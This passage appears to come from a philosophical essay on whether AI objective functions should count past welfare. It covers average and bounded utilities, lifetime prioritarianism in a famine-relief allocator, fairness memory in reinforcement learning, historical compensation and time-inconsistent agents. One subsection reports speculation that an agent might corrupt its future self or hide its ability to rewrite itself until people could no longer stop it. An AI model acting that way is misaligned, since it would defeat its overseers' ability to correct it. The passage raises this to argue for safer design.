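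With numbers like those above, the system may never reach its target. Suppose a good human life is worth 1 and the average past vertebrate life was slightly bad, at −0.01. The past total is then −5 × 10¹⁸. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 10¹⁷ people will live if humanity keeps its present size for as long as Earth remains habitable. Even if all of them have good lives, they will offset only a fiftieth of the past total. The system would have to fill other planets with happy people. If it couldn't, it would be indifferent between a flourishing future and a wretched one, because both miss the target.

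A small chance of success would be almost as troubling. The system would prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the target to any certain benefit that leaves the total below zero. Even if it seemed to have reached the target, it could not be sure, because nobody knows how much ancient fish suffered. More welfare would always make success slightly more likely, so the system would always have a reason to continue. If past animals had good lives, the system would already have met its target when it was switched on, and it would have no reason to help anyone except to guard against the total falling below zero.

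A target for F alone, such as a certain level of welfare in the district over the next ten years, does not depend on the past in any of these ways.

### Bounded functions and remote possibilities

Bounded functions have a related problem with unlikely pasts. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every transitive theory of uncertain prospects is either timid or reckless. A reckless theory ranks a tiny enough chance of a vast good above any certain good. On a timid theory, even an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff is sometimes not worth a tiny drop in its probability. An agent that maximises expected value is timid about good outcomes exactly when their value has an upper bound, so adding a bound to prevent recklessness makes the agent timid.

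Beckstead and Thomas show that timid theories depend strangely on distant times and places. Their example involves another galaxy, but it works equally well with a lost civilisation. Suppose there is a chance p that a trillion people, each with a welfare of 1, lived long ago, and that otherwise the rest of history adds up to zero. The agent can choose between two options:

- Create N new people, also at welfare 1, if the civilisation existed.
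- Create a trillion such people in a case where it did not exist, with a probability one trillionth as large as p.

The agent with utility function u(W) = W/(1 + |W|) chooses the trillion people for every finite N, even though creating the N people is a trillion times as likely to succeed. If the civilisation existed, u is already so close to its upper limit of 1 that no number of new people can add more than about a trillionth.

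They also describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that life was always good, but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. One policy modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are true, and another benefits a few people only if the records are false. An agent that maximises a bounded total may choose the second policy.

Suppose that past welfare was 10,000 according to the records, with a one-in-a-million chance that it was 0. One policy adds 10 units if the records are true, and another adds 1 unit if they are false. The first produces about ten million times as much expected welfare. But if the agent's utility function is u(W) = W/(1 + |W|), the first policy raises expected utility by only about 0.0000001, while the second raises it by 0.0000005. The slope of this function is 1/(1 + |W|)², so a unit of welfare counts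 about 100 million times as much when the total is zero as when it is 10,000 or −10,000. After a terrible history, a bounded relief system would therefore put great weight on the unlikely possibility that the suffering never happened. If it were certain about the past, it would treat small gambles almost as an agent that maximises a sum would, because the curve is nearly straight that far from zero.

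Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) uses similar cases to defend fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote facts, or on mere uncertainty about those facts. In his "Indology Objection", someone who is unsure what happened in ancient India prefers a risky option, even though she knows that she would prefer the safe one whatever she learned. An agent that maximises the expected value of a bounded function cannot have these preferences, because if it would prefer the safe option whatever the past was like, it also prefers that option when it does not know. It still faces the Egyptology problem, because a different known past can change its choice.

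Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither Wilkinson's Indology argument nor the argument from distant space and time persuasive, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. Uncertainty about the past can also cause problems for an agent that maximises an unbounded sum. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-half chance that past welfare was 2, a one-quarter chance that it was 4, a one-eighth chance that it was 8, and so on. Past welfare is certain to be finite, but its expected value is infinite, so every option has the same infinite expected total, as it did when the past itself was infinite. The agent can again break the tie by comparing what each option adds. An agent with a bounded utility function can't use this method, because how much an option adds to its utility depends on the past.

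A bounded utility function may still be the less bad option for a powerful system. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless agent, given weak further assumptions, must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. Such an agent could neglect everyone alive to pursue an extremely unlikely payoff, which seems more dangerous than a bounded agent's odd choices of gambles. A designer who wants a bound can apply it to F instead of W, which removes past welfare from the calculation. But future welfare that the agent cannot affect, such as that of people in other galaxies, would still influence its attitude to risk.

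### Paying to learn about the past

Knowledge of past welfare can be valuable to a non-additive agent even if it doesn't help predict the future, so the agent may seek it using resources that could have helped someone.

In the opening example, suppose the system thinks it equally likely that the 100 dead people had a welfare of 1 each or 5 each. If it was 1, adding the 10 new people raises the whole-history average by 0.136. If it was 5, adding them lowers the average by 0.167. Without more information, the system does not add them, because the possible loss is bigger than the equally likely gain. If it could find out the truth first, it would add them only when that raised the average, which would increase the expected average by 0.068. To find out, the system would take up to 7.8 of the 50 units of welfare that the 10 living people have between them, or almost 16%.

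The incentive isn't always this strong. The bounded agent that had to choose between a sure gain of 1 and an even chance of 2 would give up only about 0.004 units to learn whether P was 0 or −10, because its two options are almost equally good when P is −10. The value of research depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be. Both could be considerable for a system that makes large decisions about future populations, and a very capable one might even simulate past lives to study them.

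Other people can also steer an agent whose choices depend on the past. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way maximises average welfare while everyone in the Andromeda galaxy maximises total welfare. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of short-lived animals with almost no welfare and send proof that they had done so. The Milky Way's inhabitants would then have to act almost as if they cared about the total. Tarsney and Thomas do not think this is a strong reason to reject averages, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

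Someone who wanted an AI system to take more risks, or to favour a larger population, could forge records of a worse past instead of creating animals, and no future event would prove the records false. A designer could prevent this by giving the system a figure for past welfare that no evidence can change. The system would then have no reason to investigate the past for its own sake, but its willingness to gamble with living people's welfare would depend on a number the designer had made up.

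## An allocation system that remembers who was badly off

The famine's victims are dead, but an AI system can still help the many living people who have painful pasts. Suppose the relief system has one place left in a feeding programme, and two women, Mina and Tola, are equally hungry today. Mina went hungry through most of her childhood, while Tola always had enough until this year. Many people would give the place to Mina.

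A system that adds up welfare would favour Mina only if childhood hunger had left her in poorer health, so that food now did her more good. A forward-looking system would also count her poorer health. The harder question is whether the hunger strengthens her claim even if it has no lasting effects.

### Whole lives or present condition

Lifetime prioritarianism is the view that a gain counts for more the worse the person's life has gone. As a utility function, it looks like this:

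U = Σ v(pᵢ + fᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the welfare that person i has already experienced and fᵢ is the welfare still to come. The function v rises with lifetime welfare but gets flatter, so an extra unit of welfare adds less the better the person's life goes.

Suppose v is the square root function. Without help, Mina's life will contain 10 units of welfare and Tola's will contain 40. The system can add 4 units to Mina's life or 5 to Tola's. Helping Mina raises U by √14 − √10 = 0.58, and helping Tola raises it by √45 − √40 = 0.38. The system therefore helps Mina, even though Tola would gain more. If Mina's life were also going to contain 40 units without help, the system would help Tola.

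The past affects this choice even though nobody can change it. The system needs to know only about the pasts of people it can still affect, because the welfare of the dead is the same under every option and so doesn't affect the comparison. By contrast, the choices of an agent that maximises average welfare across all of history can depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

Another approach gives priority to people who are badly off *now*. It treats Mina and Tola alike, and it handles some emergencies better. Suppose a man whose life will contain 100 units of welfare is in agony, and a painkiller would give him 3 more. Mina has a mild ache, and the same painkiller would give her 1. With the square root, treating the man raises U by 0.149 and treating Mina raises it by 0.154, so a lifetime prioritarian system leaves him in agony. A less curved v makes such results rarer, but it also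 weakens Mina's priority over Tola.

Judging people by their present condition also has odd results. If two guards take turns on the night shift, one of them is worse off every night, yet the arrangement is fair because their burdens even out, and we can see that only by looking beyond the present. On the other hand, the man in agony gets no relief from his happy youth, and people in the experiments on future bias cared little about past pleasures.

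A designer could combine the two approaches, relieving severe pain first and considering people's whole lives when deciding between less urgent claims. This seems more sensible than either alone, though the designer would have to decide how severe a pain must be to come first.

### Past illness and priority for treatment

Health services have to choose between these approaches. They often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as one QALY and a year at half that quality counts as half. Norway also gives priority to patients with severe conditions, and experts there have disagreed about whether severity should include past illness.

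Barra, Broqvist and colleagues (2019), in *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion*, recount the dispute. In 2014 the Norheim commission proposed a measure based on lifetime prioritarianism. The measure compared the QALYs a patient would have over a whole life, past and future, with a norm of 80. The response was dismissive. A second group, led by Jon Magnussen, reconsidered the question and in 2015 proposed *absolute shortfall*, which counts only the future QALYs that patients stand to lose compared with healthy people of the same age.

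Suppose healthy people live to 80 in full health, and two groups of 40-year-olds develop the same new disease. One group has always been healthy. The other had an earlier illness that halved their quality of life from birth until doctors cured it at 40.

| | Always healthy until 40 | Ill from birth until 40 |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs so far | 40 | 20 |
| QALYs still to come with current treatment | 25 | 25 |
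| Loss, counting only the future | 15 | 15 |
| Loss, counting the whole life | 15 | 35 |

The Norheim measure gives the second group much higher priority, while absolute shortfall treats the groups equally.

The Magnussen group saw practical difficulties in counting past illness and also objected in principle, according to the summary of its report, *Severity of illness and priority setting in Norway* (Norwegian Ministry of Health and Care Services, 2015). The group thought that the main task of a health service is to treat disease and promote health, "not to compensate for previous health losses." It added that everyone has the same right to treatment whatever their status, and that earlier health could be part of a person's status.

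The argument about status is weak. People object to status in a hospital queue mainly because it lets the fortunate go first, whereas counting past illness would favour the unfortunate. The argument about a health service's task is better, because other institutions can compensate people for years of illness, for example through disability benefits. But a relief system that handled all of a district's aid could not leave compensation to another institution.

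Olsen (2019), in *Are all QALYs equal*, describes a heated debate about "ageist" implications, since older patients have less health left to lose. The Norwegian government's white paper then adopted future health loss. Diseases of the young still tend to take away more future years, so leaving out the past did not remove the link with age, but it did weaken it. For example, an 85-year-old who has always been healthy has passed the norm of 80 and so has no loss on the Norheim measure, but she can still have an absolute shortfall.

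In England, NICE (the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence) decides which treatments the National Health Service must fund. It also looks only at the future, defining severity as the future health that people with a condition lose under standard care. Its committees may multiply the QALYs that a treatment provides by 1.2 if patients stand to lose 12 to 18 future QALYs, or 85% to 95% of those they would otherwise have. For larger losses, the multiplier is 1.7. Since April 2026, NICE has normally accepted prices of up to £35,000 per QALY, so a multiplier of 1.7 in effect raises the limit to £59,500.

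In *Technical Support Document 23*, a guide to the calculation, Wailoo (2024) confirms that the measure ignores past health. In his example, patients aged 20 would normally have 60 more years in full health but now face 50 years at half quality. They lose 60 − 25 = 35 QALYs, enough for a weight of 1.7. Wailoo omits discounting for simplicity. At NICE's rate of 3.5% a year, the loss falls to about 13 QALYs and the weight to 1.2. Years of pain before the age of 20 would not change any of these figures.

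According to Ehlert, Norway uses the absolute measure, the Netherlands uses the proportional one and the UK uses both. All three countries therefore exclude past illness. This is only moderate evidence that past illness should not count, because health officials also want rules that are easy to apply. The rules compare conditions, and people with the same condition have different pasts. An AI system with each person's records could apply a lifetime measure more easily, although some people might not want to share their histories.

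A public dialogue that NICE commissioned in 2025 gives some support to the lifetime view. Many of the 30 participants wanted extra weight for conditions that affect young people, because they thought everyone deserves a fair chance at a long, healthy life. The group reached no consensus about age, and many were uncomfortable with older people losing out. But if the principle of a fair chance applies to someone who will die young, it seems to apply also to someone who has lost half the health of her first 40 years.

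### Giving the system a memory

A system that takes people's pasts into account has to record them. Engineers often model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The agent observes the current state and chooses an action, and its reward depends only on that state, the action and the state that follows. The process is Markovian because nothing earlier matters once the agent knows the current state.

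In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue that fairness often does not fit this model. Suppose someone is handing out 24 doughnuts to three children, who eat them immediately. After fifteen doughnuts, the state may be one doughnut and three hungry children, whether each child has had five or one child has had all fifteen. The agent has to know the history to judge what would be fair.

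Equal totals at the end may not be enough either. In another of their examples, two countries each receive 40,000 doses of a vaccine over four months. Under one plan, each country gets 10,000 doses a month. Under the other, country A gets all its doses in the first two months and country B in the last two. The totals are the same, but the second plan leaves people in country B without any vaccine for two months. Alamdari and colleagues therefore distinguish *long-term* fairness, which is assessed only at the end, from *periodic* fairness, assessed at regular intervals, and *anytime* fairness, assessed at every step.

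They fix this by adding a memory to the state. The agent observes a pair (s, m), where s is the current situation and m is the memory, and a fixed rule updates m after each action. In the doughnut example, m can be the number of doughnuts each child has received. If the fairness score at each step depends only on those numbers, the pair contains everything the agent needs, and standard reinforcement learning methods can train it.

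In their main experiment, a simulated shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of its five customers is at the counter 80% of the time, and a doughnut for an absent customer goes to waste. Unless the agent wastes the doughnut, the reward at each step is

Σ log(nᵢ + 1)

where nᵢ is the number of doughnuts customer i has had so far. A customer's first doughnut raises this sum by 0.69, while a tenth raises it by only 0.10. In effect, this is lifetime prioritarianism with doughnuts in place of welfare. Earlier rewards cancel, like the past term P, but the counts still matter because they determine how much the next doughnut is worth.

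Memory slows learning because the agent can face the same customers with many different counts. Alamdari and colleagues propose an algorithm, FairQCM, that learns more from each experience. After the agent serves someone, FairQCM calculates what the reward would have been if the earlier counts had been different, and trains on those imagined cases too. In the doughnut shop, it produced fairer results than an agent that stored the same counts without this step. It also did better than a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember. FairQCM also did best in a simulated bank that had to balance loans between two groups of applicants while making a profit.

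The paper proves that a finite memory cannot exactly store a quantity that can take infinitely many values, such as a total that might grow forever. This limit matters more in theory than in practice, because a system may never run long enough to exceed its memory.

The starting value of the memory matters more for the relief system. If every count starts at zero when the designer switches the system on, the memory leaves out Mina's childhood. The system will be fair about the food it has handed out, but it will treat Mina and Tola as if their lives had gone equally well. To apply lifetime prioritarianism, the designer would have to use evidence from before the system existed to start Mina's count below Tola's.

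### How long the memory should last

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, ask how much of the past such a memory should keep. They compare three ways to update a person's entry, Z, when that person receives a benefit u:

- No recall: Z = u
- Perfect recall: Z = Z + u
- Discounted recall: Z = gZ + u, with g between 0 and 1

Suppose Alice is alone for 10 steps and gains 1 unit at each. Then Bob arrives with an entry of zero, and from then on the system gives 1 unit per step to whoever has the lower entry. With g = 0.9, Alice's 10 units count for only 6.5 when Bob arrives.

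| Steps since Bob arrived | Perfect recall: Alice | Perfect recall: Bob | g = 0.9: Alice | g = 0.9: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

With perfect recall, Bob receives everything for 10 steps, until he has caught up. With g = 0.9, he receives everything for 5 steps, and then the two take turns. Alice stays five or six ahead in total units received, but the system no longer counts most of that lead. With no recall, Alice's head start makes no difference.

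Kumar and Yeoh suggest that perfect recall could be unfair to Alice, because she took nothing from Bob while he was absent. Whether this is right depends on how Bob was living at the time. If he was going hungry in the next village because nobody had registered him, it seems fair to let him catch up. If he was eating well in another district, his entry of zero is wrong. A better estimate of his earlier welfare would correct that error, whereas discounting would only reduce its effect over time.

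They also point to research suggesting that people give less weight to distant events when judging fairness, and that people forgive old offences more readily. This does not show that a relief system should do the same, and forgiveness is in any case up to the person who suffered the offence.

The choice of g matters a lot over long periods. If each step is a month and g = 0.9, a benefit loses half its weight in under seven months, and after ten years it has about three millionths of its original weight. With g = 0.99, it keeps 30% of that weight after ten years. A system with g = 0.9 would in effect ignore Mina's childhood, even if the designer had entered it correctly.

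Kumar and Yeoh argue for discounting mainly on practical grounds. With perfect recall, entries can grow without limit, so a learning agent keeps meeting numbers it has never seen. With discounted recall and benefits of at most 1, no entry can exceed 1/(1 − g), which is 10 for g = 0.9 and 100 for g = 0.99.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with 10 simulated recipients and 2 indivisible resources per step. The benefit to each recipient was a random number between 0 and 1, except for two advantaged recipients, whose numbers were always between 0.8 and 1. An agent that maximized only total benefit would keep choosing those two. The reward depended mainly on improvements in fairness, which they measured in some runs by the lowest entry and in others by the product of all the entries.

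Kumar and Yeoh trained each agent for 1 million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and ran every configuration 10 times. Agents with no recall produced high inequality throughout. Perfect recall worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps but got worse in longer ones, and at 10,000 steps it did no better than no recall. Agents with discounted recall could still learn fair behaviour at that length, and g = 0.99 worked well for both measures of fairness.

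Kumar and Yeoh scored every agent on the true, undiscounted totals, so the comparison did not favour discounting by definition. The agents with discounted recall still did better on those totals, which perfect recall was supposed to track.

This is a failure of learning, so it isn't evidence about what is fair. A million steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000, so every agent had fewer complete episodes to learn from when episodes were long. Agents with discounted recall still learned well enough, but agents with perfect recall did not. Kumar and Yeoh accept that perfect recall should succeed with enough training, although longer episodes require more training time. An engineer could avoid the problem here by writing a rule that always gives the resources to the two people with the lowest totals, since ten totals are easy to store. The benefits are only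 simulated numbers, so the results don't show how real people's past suffering should count.

A designer who thinks past hunger never loses its importance could therefore still use g = 0.99 in training, as long as the final test uses undiscounted totals. But if the designer also judges success by the discounted memory, old suffering counts for less, and a ranking that changes only because time passes can conflict with the agent's earlier plans.

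### Past bad luck and past wrongs

None of these memories records *why* someone was badly off. Suppose Mina went hungry because of a drought, while her neighbour Sami went hungry because an official stole his family's grain. If each lost 10 units of welfare and their lives were otherwise equally good, lifetime prioritarianism gives them the same priority. But the official owes Sami compensation for the grain, while nobody owes Mina compensation, however poor she remains. The official would still owe Sami even if Sami later became rich and lifetime prioritarianism gave him hardly any priority.

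To handle claims like Sami's, a system needs a record of who wronged whom and whether anyone has made up for it. A whole-history utility function can use this record to rank a history in which the official steals the grain and later repays it above one in which he steals it and never repays it, even if total welfare is the same. By the time the system chooses, it cannot prevent the theft, but it can still influence whether anyone makes up for it, so a past wrong can change what the system should do.

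The relief agency may also owe compensation for its own mistakes. If a software error left Mina off last year's list, the agency owes her something for the food she missed, even if other people are hungrier today. A system that allocated food only by present need would ignore this debt. A separate process might handle such debts better, because with a single welfare score, the system could ignore a debt whenever someone else would benefit slightly more.

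Compensation usually aims to make people as well off as they would have been without the wrong. That is fairly simple to work out for a sack of grain stolen last year, but for older wrongs it requires guessing how decades would have gone otherwise.

The philosopher George Sher argues in *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (1981) that this is one reason old claims fade. Suppose a law school unjustly rejected an applicant who would otherwise have become a well-paid lawyer. She deserves compensation, but not thirty years of a lawyer's salary, since she would have had to earn most of it through work she never did. The more a victim's better position would have depended on what people did after the wrong, the less of it she can claim. After several generations, nearly all of it would have depended on such later actions. Sher concludes that very old wrongs call for little compensation, though recent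 ones can still call for a great deal.

The non-identity problem also makes it hard to say that the original wrong left most descendants worse off. In *Transgenerational Compensation* (2005), Sher looks instead at a later wrong, the failure to compensate. If the official never repaid Sami's parents, and the family was still poor because of this after Sami was born, the failure to pay harmed Sami himself. If nobody then compensates Sami, the same can happen to his children. On this account, a claim can last for generations, but each generation has to show that the failure to pay harmed it.

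Jeremy Waldron is more sceptical in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992). He doubts that there is always a fact about what people would have freely chosen to do with land or goods taken from them. The owners might have kept their land, sold it or gambled it away. He also argues that a change in circumstances can supersede an injustice. Suppose several groups each have their own water hole, and one group unjustly forces its way into another's. Then a drought dries up every hole except that one. The owners would now have to share it anyway, so the intruders no longer act unjustly by drinking from it.

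Waldron still thinks that people should remember past injustices, and he sees value in symbolic payments that acknowledge them. He also expects that a serious effort to reduce poverty now would often help the victims' descendants. But his argument may encourage wrongdoers to keep what they took until circumstances change. A relief system should at least not treat its own delay in paying compensation as a reason to pay less.

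Neither philosopher's argument supports the fixed rate of forgetting in Z = gZ + u. Sher argues that a claim fades as later choices come to matter more than the original wrong. Waldron argues that a claim can remain at full strength for a century and then lose its force because of a single drought. A system that followed either of them would need to know what had happened since the wrong, and could infer very little from the number of steps that had passed.

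### Keeping redress possible

Victims can receive redress only if they still exist. This could matter for AI models, if any of them can suffer, which nobody has established. A developer that permanently deleted a retired model could not later make up for any harm it had done to that model.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a developer can use them to run the model again. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview models about their development and use when it retires them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. In August 2026, Anthropic's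 *Model deprecations* page still included the promise to preserve weights and said the company hoped to make past models publicly available again.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the announcement in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, calling the steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs," though he also wanted practical ways to keep some access to older models. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* asks why preservation matters. One answer is that it might make later redress possible. Anthropic describes the commitment as a small, low-cost way to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors," and keeping the weights does not commit it to compensation. But if researchers later found good evidence that a retired model had suffered, the developer would have more options than if it had deleted the weights.

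The promise does not cover models that a company trains but never releases or uses much internally, and it could end if the company closed. It is also unclear who should receive the redress. Running the model again under better conditions might benefit the being that suffered, if that being was the model as a whole. But if each conversation involved a separate being, starting a new conversation with the same weights might benefit only a new being.

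The weights also do not record how people treated the model after training. To know what needed redress, a developer would have to keep records of its conversations or working conditions, which could conflict with users' privacy.

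## An agent whose objective drops the past as time passes

An allocation system that gives past suffering less weight as time passes may rank two people differently next year even if nothing new happens to either of them. A forward-looking utility function changes more drastically, because each period's welfare drops out completely once the period ends. A forward-looking agent in effect has a different utility function at every moment.

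Dropping the past is harmless if the utility function is a simple sum, because past welfare adds the same amount to every option. A relief system that plans to build a clinic this year and dig wells next year will still choose to dig the wells when the time comes, unless it has learned something new.

If a system maximizes average welfare, dropping past lives from the average can reverse its plan. Suppose 20 people will live in the first period with a welfare of 1 each, and 10 in the second with a welfare of 5 each. In the second period, the system could also help 10 more people come into existence, each with a welfare of 3.

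| | Without the new people | With the new people |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the first period | 70/30 = 2.33 | 100/40 = 2.5 |
| Average after the first period, with that period dropped | 50/10 = 5 | 80/20 = 4 |

Before the first period, the system plans to add the new people. After that period, it decides against adding them, although it has learned nothing new and nobody's prospects have changed. A system that averages over the whole of history still compares 2.33 with 2.5, so it carries out the plan. However, its decisions depend on the lives of people who are already dead, which is the basis of the Egyptology objection.

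A bound on future welfare can have the same effect. When the bounded agent chose between a sure gain of 1 and an even chance of 2, it gambled only if the rest of its total was bad. Suppose its designer applies the bound only to F, and a year with a welfare of −10 comes before the choice. Before that year, the agent plans to gamble. Once the year is over, F no longer includes the −10, so the agent takes the sure gain.

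### Which objectives can safely forget

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask when a goal can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Under one condition they discuss, the Memoryless axiom, putting the same event at the start of two possible histories never changes which is better. Ranking histories by average welfare violates this axiom. A history with ten people at welfare 5 has a higher average than one with the same ten plus ten more at welfare 3, but it has a lower average if both histories start with an additional 20 people at welfare 1.

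Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions if and only if their utility function has the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first event, h is everything that follows, r(t) is the reward for the event, and γ(t) is a discount factor that can depend on what the event was. If γ(t) is always 1, the objective is a plain sum of rewards. The exponential functions from the case of bounded totals also have this form, with γ(t) = e^(−cw) for an event with welfare w. An agent with an objective that doesn't have this form will sometimes change its mind if it applies the same function to the future alone.

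Adding up welfare is not enough to keep an agent's plans consistent if the agent discounts in the wrong way. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of an agent that divides the value of a payment t days away by 1 + t. On Monday it compares 16 units on Tuesday, worth 8 to it, with 30 units on Wednesday, worth 10, and plans to wait. On Tuesday the 16 units are worth 16 and the 30 units only 15, so it takes the 16. Multiplying a payment's value by the same factor for each day of delay avoids this reversal, because the relative value of the two payments then never changes. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that economists adopted this constant rate because it was easy to work with, and that rationality does not require it.

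A designer who wants consistent plans can choose an additive utility function with a constant discount rate, or no discounting, and leave the past out. Consistency is therefore a reason to include the past only if the designer has some other reason to reject additive functions.

Such reasons include the repugnant conclusion and an additive agent's willingness to stake everything on tiny chances. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds that philosophers dispute whether a person's well-being is a sum over time. It discusses an objective that adds up rewards as the person's successive selves would judge them. In its example, this objective can favour influencing a man, Bob, to become a conspiracy theorist, because the later Bob would rate the results highly. Defending that outcome also requires assuming that we can compare the rewards of Bob's different selves.

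### Binding or rewriting the later self

An agent that foresees a change in its objective has a reason to prevent it. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that such an agent would, in some sense, regard its future selves as other agents. A naive version of the averaging system would prepare houses for the ten new people and then refuse to add them. A more sophisticated version would look for a way to commit itself to adding them before the first period ended.

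Adding the new people raises total welfare to 100, and the system would give up as much as 6.67 of those units to guarantee the plan, since 93.33/40 is also 2.33. If that loss fell on the people in the first period, they could lose a third of their welfare. After that period, the system would give up as much as 10 units to escape the commitment, because 40/10 equals the average of 4 that it would get by keeping the commitment.

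Suppose the commitment uses up 5 units, the system wrongly believes the commitment cannot be undone, and undoing it uses up another 5. The new people never exist, and the existing people have less. The average over both periods is 2 and the average in the second period is 4.5, so the result is worse by either standard than never planning to add anyone.

The agent could instead rewrite its utility function. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent would then divide each amount by 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the agent values the 16 units at 8 and the 30 units at 10, and it waits as planned. To do this, it needs a clock but no record of past welfare.

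To keep its plan, the averaging system would have to remember that 20 people lived and that their welfare came to 20, as well as tracking the time. Rewriting its objective would in effect add a past term that began on the day of the rewrite. If a designer gave it a whole-history function from the start, it would have no reason to rewrite or bind itself, because the later system would already agree with the earlier one.

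Some ways of binding a later self are dangerous. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent might reduce its later self's intelligence, or corrupt its information, so that the later self would think it safer to follow the old plan than to make a new one. A relief system impaired in this way might keep digging wells after the groundwater had run out. They also suggest that an agent might hide its ability to rewrite itself until people could no longer stop it. These are speculations about hypothetical agents, but they support Miller and Yampolskiy's advice that programmers choose time-consistent utility functions where they can.

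### Stakeholders who discount at different rates

An AI system may serve several people whose own plans are consistent and still be inconsistent itself. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, introduces the problem with an agent that can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the discount factor for play is 0.5 per day. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values together:

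| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onward. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and postpones the work by another day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan of the four.

The same thing can happen to a household robot that serves two people whose discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves the problem in general. He assumes that the robot's combined preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and are dynamically consistent, that the robot is indifferent whenever both people are, and that each person's preferences affect the robot's.

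The core of the proof compares two plans that start with the same action, so that today's rewards cancel. Let A and B be how much better one plan is than the other from tomorrow onward, for Alice and for Bob, and let a and b be the weights the robot gives them. Judged from today, the difference between the plans is

0.9aA + 0.5bB

If the robot has a discount factor γ of its own and keeps the same weights tomorrow, the difference must also be

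γ(aA + bB)

For some pairs of plans, Bob is indifferent and Alice is not, so B is zero and γ has to be 0.9. For other pairs, Alice is indifferent and Bob is not, so γ has to be 0.5. Since γ cannot be both, fixed weights work only if Alice and Bob discount at the same rate.

Pitis's solution is for the robot to multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor after each step. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the ratio between them is 0.9 to 0.5 after one step and about 19 to 1 after five. This also stops the procrastinator from putting off work indefinitely. On the second day, working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works.

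The robot's rewards now depend on history, which is what "non-Markovian" means in Pitis's title, but the robot only has to track one extra number for each person. Because the discount factors are constant here, it can work out the weights from the number of steps that have passed, without knowing whether Alice or Bob has suffered. Pitis's theorem therefore gives designers a reason to build in a memory, but not to count past suffering.

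### Letting old weights fade

The changing weights keep the robot on its first plan by making Bob's wishes count for less and less. At the fifth step, Bob cares about that step as much as he once cared about the first, but his wishes count for a nineteenth as much as Alice's. After ten steps, they count for about 1/357 as much. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship because preferences at the start decide everything that follows. Pitis objects that people today should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

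His compromise, "historical discounting", moves each weight part of the way back to its starting value at every step:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × starting weight

Here γᵢ is the person's own discount factor, γ is the system's, and η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1, the first plan stays in effect forever. With η = 0, the weights reset at every step, and the procrastinator goes back to playing every day.

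Suppose γ and η are both 0.9, and Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 1. Alice's weight stays at 1. Bob's falls over five steps to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and then 0.225, and it never goes below 0.2. After the fifth step, Alice counts about 4.4 times as much as Bob instead of 19 times.

Pitis tests the method on a procrastinator whose preference shifts from daily play to occasional play over the first ten steps.

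| η | Best course of action | Value as judged at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

With historical discounting, the agent is not strictly dynamically consistent, because it eventually departs from the plan that looked best at the start. With η = 0.98, the first planner loses only 0.002 from this, because it discounts the future heavily. With η = 0.9, the agent could still gain 0.095 at the first step by binding itself, so its incentive to do so is smaller but remains.

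A simpler alternative is to reset the weights every N steps. In the original example, the procrastinator would then play every N steps, while with a high enough η it plays only once. Neither method determines how the system should choose its own discount factor, which Pitis leaves open as a normative question.

In historical discounting, the earlier planner's influence fades over time. The formula resembles the discounted recall of an allocation system, but it doesn't include anyone's past welfare, so despite its name, historical discounting does not discount past suffering.

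### Depending on a past that never happened

Remembering the past does not guarantee consistency. Bowling and colleagues propose an axiom called Sequential Consistency, which says that the best way to continue after a history must be the same whether that history is certain or only one of several possibilities. In their notation, for any history h, continuations A and B, and set of prospects C,

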